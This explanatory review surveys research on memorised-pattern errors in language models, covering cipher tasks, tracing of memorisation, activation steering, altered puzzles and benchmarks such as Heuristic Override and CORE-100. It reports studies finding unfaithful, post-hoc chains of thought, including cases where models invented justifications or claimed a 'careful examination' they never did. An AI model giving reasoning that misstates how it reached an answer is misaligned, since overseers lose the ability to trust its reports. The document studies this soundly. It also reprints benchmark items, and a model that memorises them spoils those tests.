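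The researchers then told GPT-4 to go through the word as before but to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and in one version to think of the letter silently. Accuracy dropped to about the level of answering with no steps. Many of the answers were words connected with codes or computing, such as "encryption" and "Instagram". Without the decoded letters written out, the model produced words that the topic made probable.

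Errors in the worked example mattered much less. GPT-4 did about as well when the researchers filled the example with random letters, or described rot-13 while demonstrating rot-14. The example seems mainly to have shown the model what format to use, while the letters the model wrote itself gave it evidence for the answer. He et al. found a similar pattern in open reasoning models on mathematics. Shuffling the sentences of a finished reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since one sentence still contained the answer, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain.

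The cipher study is a limited guide to other tasks. Prabhakar and colleagues ran each test once, and they used GPT-2's probabilities and a public collection of web text in place of the developers' unpublished training data. The four conditions they describe in detail may also be unusual. They report that across all shifts the final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, but in the table this is true only of improbable strings in rot-4.

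Later work found some of the same behaviour in newer models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. GPT-4o wrote correct steps but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", replacing a nonsense word with an English one. This is one case from a model that was not trained to reason at length. However, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% to 92% depending on how probable the answer was (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*).

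*Strategy-Induct* (2026) repeated the comparison across shifts with a method that generates more explicit instructions for the task. The gains were larger on uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions covered what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. The instructions also helped two early reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low effort, which suggests that these models still made some avoidable errors when using their own chains of thought.

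## How do memorised patterns enter the reasoning itself?

A model also writes its chain of thought by picking probable tokens, so familiar text can influence every step. On the altered cowboy riddle, a model might write that this is a classic puzzle, and then that the trick is the horse's name. Each step follows plausibly from the last, but the model is only reproducing a memorised solution.

A chain can also justify an answer that the model favoured before it wrote the first step. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, and it calls a chain spurious when the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. Making the chain longer fixes neither problem, and ordinary mistakes can accumulate over the extra steps.

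### Tracing wrong tokens to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, measured how closely the tokens in a chain follow patterns in the training text. This requires a searchable copy of that text, which few developers provide, so they mainly used one open model, OLMo 2 13B Instruct. It is not a reasoning model in the current sense and wrote out steps because the prompt contained worked examples. They gave it four tasks, each in an ordinary and a rare version:

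| Task | Change in the rare version | With steps: ordinary → rare | Without steps: ordinary → rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | Larger numbers, decimals or binary | 82.0% → 25.6% | Not reported |
| Formulas from those problems | Same changes | 89.8% → 39.3% | 33.3% → 11.3% |
| Counting a fruit in a list | Rarer fruits or longer lists | 43.1% → 19.2% | 40.5% → 21.4% |
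| Capitalising a book title | Capitalise only the last word | 26.7% → 53.1% | 87.5% → 47.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make models depend more on memorised patterns, because the accuracy gap between ordinary and rare versions of a task is wider when models write out steps. On formulas, the gap is 51 points with steps and 22 without. But steps more than tripled accuracy on the rare formulas, and the proportional loss was smaller with them (56% against 66%). The rare versions are also harder, since binary arithmetic and long lists allow more mistakes. Steps did the clearest harm on ordinary book titles, which the model usually capitalised correctly without steps and usually got wrong with them.

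To trace a token, the method takes the 20 tokens that the model rated likeliest at that position. It then checks whether the model's ranking of them matches how often each one occurs in a similar context in the training text. For the words immediately before the token, the score is

$$\text{local score}=\rho\big(\{P(x_i\mid\text{context})\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \{f(w,x_i)\}_{i=1}^{20}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation, $x_i$ is a candidate token, and $f(w,x_i)$ counts how often $x_i$ follows the preceding words $w$ in the training text. A score near 1 means the model's preferences follow these frequencies closely. A mid-range score measures the same correlation using the most influential words in the answer so far, and a long-range score uses the most influential words in the question. The highest of the three scores indicates the dominant source.

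In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list of two rare fruits. It went through the list item by item, then wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and "5" had a local score of 0.81, compared with a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03.

For each task and version, Li and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers, used a step-checking model to find the first faulty step, and had GPT-4o pick out the wrong tokens in it. The local source dominated most often. Its share of wrong tokens fell from 67% in the ordinary version to 47% in the rare one for word problems, and from 52% to 44% for formulas. It rose from 52% to 66% in counting and stayed at 65% in capitalisation. In the word problems, the mid-range source's share rose from 13% to 30%, which offset most of the local source's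 fall. Li and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar problems may push the model towards more structured reasoning. But a high mid-range score also reflects memorisation, in this case an association with words the model has already written, so earlier words in a chain can prompt later errors.

The 67% figure does not mean that memorisation caused two-thirds of the errors, because one source always ranks highest, even when all three scores are low. A better check is how well the scores locate the errors, and they do help, though modestly. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

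Scores were generally higher on the two mathematical tasks than on counting and capitalisation. They were also higher on rare versions than on ordinary ones, except in counting. Correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones in the ordinary versions, but lower in the rare ones. Reliance on frequent patterns therefore seems to help on familiar problems and hurt on unfamiliar ones. The differences were small in a repeat with a 7-billion-parameter model. Correct answers scored 0.39 and incorrect answers 0.36 in the ordinary versions, while in the rare versions correct answers scored 0.44 and incorrect answers 0.47.

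### Recall and computation inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the balance between recall and reasoning in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations at the last token of a question, just before the model starts to answer. They averaged them over questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic, and over questions that need memory, such as the capital of a country. The difference between the averages is a direction $r$ in the space of activations:

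$$r=\bar h_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar h_{\text{memory}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha r$$

Adding a positive multiple of $r$ to the activations $h$ makes them more like those for reasoning questions, and adding a negative multiple does the opposite. Hong and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, pushing the activations towards reasoning raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 29% to 45% and Llama 3's from 24% to 34%, but Mistral's by only one point. On GSM8K, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points. Pushing the activations towards memory raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro's memory questions by 6 to 13 points.

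They also pushed the models away from reasoning on GSM8K and on its renumbered version, GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, and a slight push improved GSM8K scores a little. This suggests that the models have partly memorised the published questions.

In another test, Hong and colleagues selected 184 exam questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the wrong side, such as a memory question with activations like those of a reasoning question. When they pushed the activations to the other side, the model answered 21% of the questions correctly. Since every original answer was wrong, accuracy could only rise, and a random disturbance might also have corrected a few. One of the corrected errors came from too much reasoning. The model was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, and it reasoned from the wavelength that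 the speed would fall to a quarter. After a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed does not depend on frequency.

The researchers chose which way to push based on the type of question, which isn't labelled in ordinary use, and tuned the strength on separate examples. They also tested only short answers, so the direction may not control a reasoning model's chain of several thousand tokens.

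Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that a network can recall and compute at once, although a single direction suggests that more of one means less of the other. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition and gave 5% of the training examples a false sum, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of the false sum differed from the true one, so the model could only memorise it. Early in training, the model gave the true sums even for these examples. Later it learned the false ones, while still adding new numbers correctly.

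Du and colleagues then checked which first digit each layer favoured on the falsified examples. One intermediate layer favoured the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10%. The next layer favoured the true digit about 0% of the time and the memorised digit about 100%. The network was still doing much of the addition, but its last layers overrode the result. In one example, the model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028. A neuron that normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 had almost stopped responding to this sum, but not to others in that range.

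In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires finding the mentor first. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the memorised false answer also became less probable, even though a model that has memorised an answer to the whole question doesn't need to identify the mentor. The recall therefore depended partly on the reasoning.

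A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have computed the right answer. This fits the cipher experiments, in which GPT-4 sometimes decoded every letter correctly and then wrote a more common word. A chain of thought might therefore help by writing down a computed result before later layers override it. Du and colleagues did not test this idea, and their models were tiny, wrote no chains of thought, and had memorised random errors rather than famous riddles.

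### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking can also help models recall facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it without thinking when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which reversed the order of the original sentence.

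Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that direct answers had missed, and at most 20% of facts the model had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11 points on facts from popular ones.

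None of these questions requires a calculation, so the benefit must have another explanation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two in *Thinking to Recall*. The first is that some of the benefit comes from generating extra tokens, regardless of their content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Accuracy on this set peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Filler was almost useless on the rotation problems tested by He and colleagues, probably because those problems need intermediate results and recalling a single fact does not.

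The other explanation is that related facts help the model recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named the wrong ruler. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from this chain, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off, and it again answered correctly.

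But the model supplies these facts itself, and some are false. On the hard factual questions, chains with only true facts led to a correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 26% for chains with at least one false fact. On simpler template questions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains written for the same question. Chains with false facts still led to correct answers less often, but the difference was much smaller.

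When a model writes down related material it recalls, the associated answer becomes more probable. This helps when that answer is right, but on an altered question it is usually wrong. If a model starts its reasoning on the altered surgeon riddle by recalling the original and its point about prejudice, "mother" becomes more likely before the model considers the edit. Neither study included altered questions, so neither can show how often this happens.

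### What training for reasoning adds to a chain

A model that has started towards the familiar answer can still notice the mismatch and turn back. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether reasoning models do this more often and whether it helps. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on text and image tasks, and had GPT-4o label the behaviours in each. For every behaviour they calculated

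$$\text{lift}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{behaviour present})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{behaviour absent})$$

The table shows how common four of the behaviours were and their lift in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test that compared chains on the same problem. In that test, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote eight chains for each of 250 competition problems.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift, text tasks | Lift, same problem |
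|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | 66% (MATH-500) | 68% (MATH-500) | +80 | +31 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning mostly increases behaviours that do little to predict whether the answer is right. Their conclusion holds for doubt and for testing alternatives, but less well for self-correction. Models correct themselves more on hard problems, where they also fail more, and this makes self-correction look less predictive when the data are pooled across problems. Among responses to the same problem, self-correction predicted a correct answer almost as well as matched confidence, meaning confidence that GPT-4o judged to be justified. The figures for matched confidence are probably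 too high, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it made that judgement.

Self-correction helped reasoning models most after a mistake. On MATH-500, they still reached the right answer in 41% of responses with a detected flaw, compared with 18% for the other models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, the other models recovered more often (25% compared with 11%) and were slightly more accurate overall. They also took more shortcuts, which often worked. The study did not include altered puzzles. Shortcuts would fail more often on those, and a model might also "correct" a proper reading of the question back to the familiar one.

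### What a written chain reveals

Reading a chain of thought does not reliably show whether the model reasoned or recited. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the chain short after each sentence and makes the model answer. If the answer stays the same from some point on, the steps after that point probably did not produce it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined this test with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe could often predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from the start of the chain. Another model that read only the text could not do so until much later. In 215 of 522 chains by R1, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability from beginning to end. In one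 of these, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's answer became predictable only gradually, at about the same rate from the activations as from the text, so R1 seems to have needed the chain to reach its answers there.

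On a question about Python, R1's chain overcame a familiar pattern. The chain at first favoured the output that Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. After the chain mentioned that the question specified Python 3, both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. Across R1's MMLU chains, such reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about half as common per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. They therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than not, although their timing did not reliably match the changes in the probe's output.

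A chain of thought may accurately show where an answer came from even if the model settled on that answer early. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong initial preference mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain, while unfaithful chains were more likely when the preference was weak.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions between chains of thought. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both. In one chain it compared the hemispheres, and in the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.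 Either argument might seem plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" before it produced them. The researchers could partly detect such leanings in models' activations before the chain began.

By their strict criteria, this happened in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Claude's rate rose slightly when the budget grew from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It often declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget, but sometimes invented reasons to answer "yes" or "no" with the large one.

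Models can also reach a correct answer through incomplete reasoning. On a problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every *n* for which $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination" and correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. Even a gap this obvious doesn't show that the model recalled the published answer, because Arcuschin and colleagues found similar leaps on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended.

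## Do reasoning models still favour probable answers and common tasks?

The questions a model gets wrong can also help show whether it reasons or repeats memorised patterns. If a reasoning model works out its answers, its accuracy should depend on how hard a question is, not on how common the answer or task is in ordinary text.

### The "embers" hypothesis

Autoregression means predicting each token from the tokens before it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that training a language model to do this leaves traces in everything the model does, including tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. The paper compares these traces to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a skeleton that evolved for four legs.

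They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and probability should not matter. They also predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and GPT-4's results included these:

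| Task | Comparison | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% or 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |

GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder but has no everyday use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also had to decode a sentence written in a shift cipher with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer on the internet than a shift of 13. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are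 not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The apocalypse sentence looks like a memorised-pattern error, because the model replaced the correct text with other fluent text. A gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers is weaker evidence, since a preference for real words also corrects slips when the answer is probable. Some of the errors on improbable answers may therefore be ordinary slips that went uncorrected.

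### The test of o1-preview

The same researchers ran o1-preview on part of their test set soon after its release (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It usually did better than the five older models, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable. Probability had this effect on all four tasks where they varied it: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing a list, and swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it.

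On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranges from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. This gap is no narrower than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 scored so low on improbable answers that its gap had little room to grow. Training for reasoning seems to have raised accuracy on both probable and improbable answers without eliminating the effect of probability.

Task rarity mattered much less. McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of five tasks, such as making an acronym from the first letters of a list of words (common) or from the second letters (rare). Older models often did far worse on the rare version, while o1-preview scored about the same on both. For acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

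Scores this high create a ceiling effect, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting task, the first letter was usually enough to put the words in order, so they wrote new lists in which every word began with "i". On these lists, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. The researchers also compared shifts of 13 and 12 on messages of varying probability. Accuracy was similar for the two shifts when the message was highly probable, but higher for the more common shift, 13, when it was not.

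OpenAI hid o1-preview's chains of thought but reported their length in tokens. On all four tasks that varied how probable the answer was, the model tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly equal. Token counts can therefore show a difference in difficulty that accuracy does not. They do not show that long reasoning caused the errors, since a hard question tends to produce both a long chain and a wrong answer.

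McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the preference remained. The bias may enter as the model writes its chain of reasoning, as it did in the cipher experiments of Prabhakar and colleagues. The model may also produce several lines of reasoning and select the one whose answer seems most plausible, which would again favour probable text. McCoy and colleagues could not test either explanation because the chains were hidden. They propose adding components that make no probabilistic judgements, such as a module that runs Python code, because a program that shifts letters by 12 is as reliable on nonsense as on English.

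### Later models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the whole o1 test on a 2026 reasoning model, but some studies cover parts of it. *Strategy-Induct* reports results for OpenAI's o3-mini on all 25 cipher shifts, with 25 words for each. With a plain step-by-step prompt, o3-mini decoded 93.6% of the words at low effort, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high. Raising only the reasoning effort therefore cut its errors from 40 to 10 in 625 words. GPT-4o scored 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 44.2%.

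More reasoning can therefore remove most errors on rare shifts, at least when the answer is probable. All the words came from the most probable group in Prabhakar and colleagues' data, so these results don't show whether o3-mini would still make errors on improbable words. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* found that small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models are still biased towards some shifts when the coded text is random, but they answered without extended reasoning.

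Ordinary chess and atomic chess are a more recent pair of common and rare tasks. Moves are written the same way in both, but in atomic chess a capture also removes the capturing piece and most pieces next to it. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Both models had marked difficulty with these positions. The title refers to cases in which a model's reasoning included the fact that a move was unsafe under atomic rules, but the model still played it.

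### Sayings and sequences that the model must break

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Several of the winning tasks require a model to depart from a familiar text or a repeated pattern. One of them, Memo Trap, gives the start of a famous saying and asks for a different ending. For example, a prompt might ask the model to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and the model makes an error if it writes the usual ending, "fonder".

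Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, retested nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. They set different reasoning budgets and told the models to use all of their thinking tokens. The five tasks closest to memorised-pattern errors gave these results:

| Task | What the model must do | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | o3 and o4-mini improved; Claude Sonnet 4 got worse when it began to reason |
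| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeated sequence | Claude Sonnet 4 improved; the others improved or stayed level |
| Resisting Correction | Copy an ungrammatical sentence without fixing it | All three improved |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Claude Sonnet 4 improved; the others changed little |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after many others that share a different answer | Little change, with most scores near perfect |

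Longer reasoning also made little difference on the other four tasks, which involve logic, negation, judging which information is useful and judging bets. It therefore did not cause the harm that larger model size once had. Gema and colleagues conclude that increasing model size and lengthening reasoning lead to different failures. They then built five new tasks on which longer reasoning often did lower accuracy.

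These results are encouraging for repeated-pattern errors, but most of them compare more thinking with less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 could run with thinking off, since o3 and o4-mini have no such setting. On Memo Trap, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell when thinking was turned on, then stayed steady as the reasoning grew longer. One possible cause is that the model wrote out the familiar saying in its reasoning, which made the usual ending more probable. Gema and colleagues did not test this. They also gave the model different instructions, telling it "Don't think" when thinking was off and to use up its budget when thinking was on.

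The contest tasks had also been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them.

### Habits of everyday advice

Some memorised patterns are rules of thumb rather than particular texts. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which is common and usually sensible advice for short distances but here would leave the car at home.

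Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built the Heuristic Override Benchmark from questions of this kind. Each has a cue that favours a habitual choice, because one option is nearer, quicker or cheaper, or has a name that sounds right. Each also has an unstated requirement that makes this choice wrong. The benchmark contains 500 prompts, including 142 basic questions and several kinds of edited versions. Li and colleagues put every prompt to 14 models ten times, and another model graded the answers. Average accuracy on the basic questions was 84.2%, but it varied with the kind of requirement:

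| Unstated requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop must still be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged only 40% on similar questions with unstated physical requirements.

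Li and colleagues wrote versions of 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. This shows that the cue influences the answer, but the models may not have noticed the requirement more often when the cue was weaker. In the weak version of the car-wash question, the car wash is about two miles away. Many people would drive that far for any errand, so a model can give the right answer without considering where the car needs to be.

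They also rewrote the questions to remove the requirement. In one, the user only needs to collect a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. Eleven of the 14 models were less accurate on the rewritten questions, and the average fell from 84.2% to 73.9%. Some models may therefore have recommended driving in the original question because they tend to choose the more demanding option, not because they inferred that the car must be there.

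Li and colleagues no longer treat this drop as proof, because the rewritten questions differed from the originals in more than the requirement. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and human graders agreed less with the automatic grader on the rewritten ones.

### A stricter test with paired questions

In July 2026 the team therefore tested ten models on CORE-100, a set of 100 more closely matched pairs. The two versions of a question differ in length by at most two words, and human raters agreed that the change reverses the best choice. Li and colleagues measured each model's selectivity:

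$$S=p_{\text{requirement present}}-p_{\text{requirement absent}}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model chooses the option that meets the requirement, such as driving. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always recommends driving scores 0. The table shows six of the ten models. Its last column gives accuracy on questions where an object must be at the destination.

| Model | Chosen when required | Chosen when not required | Selectivity | Presence questions |
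|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |

DeepSeek R1 did well here, although it had answered only 58% of the original benchmark's presence questions correctly. Reasoning may have helped, but Li and colleagues ran every model only at the provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking cannot show how much of R1's selectivity came from its chain of thought.

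Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt changed selectivity by no more than 0.013 in either direction for four models, including R1. Of three such prompts, only one gave any model a statistically reliable gain. An instruction to break the goal into steps or resources raised R1's selectivity by 0.04. Another prompt, outside the main comparison, asked the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This made R1 far more likely to respect requirements that did not exist, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A chain of reasoning that starts from the wrong consideration can replace one automatic response with another.

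### Answering before any reasoning

Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer to three questions, about a car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability in every phrasing of the car-wash question.

The purpose of a trip affected Qwen3.5-27B's answer, but not enough to override its habit of favouring walking over short distances. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, the model's odds were about 450 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance, they were about 11 to 1, lower by a factor of about 40 but still in favour of walking. As the distance grew, the preference for walking faded in much the same way for both destinations.

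When Qwen3.5-27B wrote full answers on the benchmark, it got 78% of the presence questions right. Three other open models also did better in writing than their immediate preferences suggested. But GPT-OSS-120B, the only model whose immediate preference was to drive to the car wash, got only 32% of the presence questions right in writing. The tests of immediate preferences and written answers used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how writing affects accuracy, and the effect may differ between models.

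What a model writes first can greatly affect its answer to a single question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked about the car wash 20 times and never recommended driving. When the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering, it recommended driving in 85% of trials. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instruction gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score over 100 trials, but only 0% to 30% when it was part of a long system prompt. Neither study included a version of the question for which walking was right, so an instruction that made the model always recommend driving would have looked just as successful.

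Even a model that recognises the requirement may not act on it. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and included numbers that prompt a calculation. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek R1 did so in 23.8%. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but still went along with the request in 44% of cases. These results overstate how often models fail this way in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had fooled a strong reasoning model. When later asked without the misleading task, the models could often state the facts they had failed to apply.

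## What happens when a well-known puzzle is altered?

Altered puzzles are the simplest test of memorised-pattern errors, and people have shared examples online for years. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a collection on GitHub, contains dozens of them. One puts a dead cat into Schrödinger's box with the radioactive material and the poison, and asks how likely the cat is to be alive a day later. No model tested reliably answered zero. Another asks how to measure exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug. This is impossible, because those jugs can only measure multiples of 6 litres, but no model gave a proper answer. cpldcpu reported that models were improving, especially since the arrival of OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering. Larger studies have found more mixed results.

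### Hard puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues took 97 famous puzzles and edited each one by hand until the answer was obvious. In one of the originals, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person switches every locker between open and closed, the second switches every second locker, the third every third, and so on. The ten lockers with perfect-square numbers end up open. In the variant, only the first two people walk past, so the first opens every locker, the second closes half of them, and 50 stay open. A Gemini model answered 10 for both versions.

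Four people graded the answers from ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with thinking off.

| Model | Type | Originals | Variants | Variant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 points |
| o1 | Reasoning | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Other | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
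| Gemma 3 27B | Other | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Other | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Other | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |

The gaps are calculated from the accuracies in the paper's table. The paper's text gives gaps of 9.1 points for o3 and 54 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which don't match the table.

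On average, the four reasoning models solved 64% of the variants and the other six solved 31%. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and did better on the originals, so thinking may not explain all of the difference. Three of the four still scored about 27 to 31 points lower on the variants than on the originals, a drop close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking.

Models fail on altered puzzles less often in general than these accuracies suggest. The people writing the variants were told to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer or reused its solution, and to try another edit if the models did neither. The set therefore contains edits that at least one model had already failed on. If the writers tested their edits on older models, the set may also favour newer ones such as o3.

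Malek and colleagues also checked eight models' responses for material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution. On the variants, GPT-4o's responses contained such material in 63 of its 78 errors, compared with 32 of 39 for o1 and 30 of 36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two reasoning models made about half as many errors as GPT-4o, but the share with carried-over material was just over 80% for all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced almost the whole original solution in 20 of its errors, and o1 did so in 22.

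One of these errors came from a variant of the Linda problem, a well-known psychology test. The original describes Linda as a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is the first, because two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The variant states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement, so the answer is already in the text. o1 recognised the Linda problem, described its "classic form", explained the rule about two things together, and wrongly chose the bank teller.

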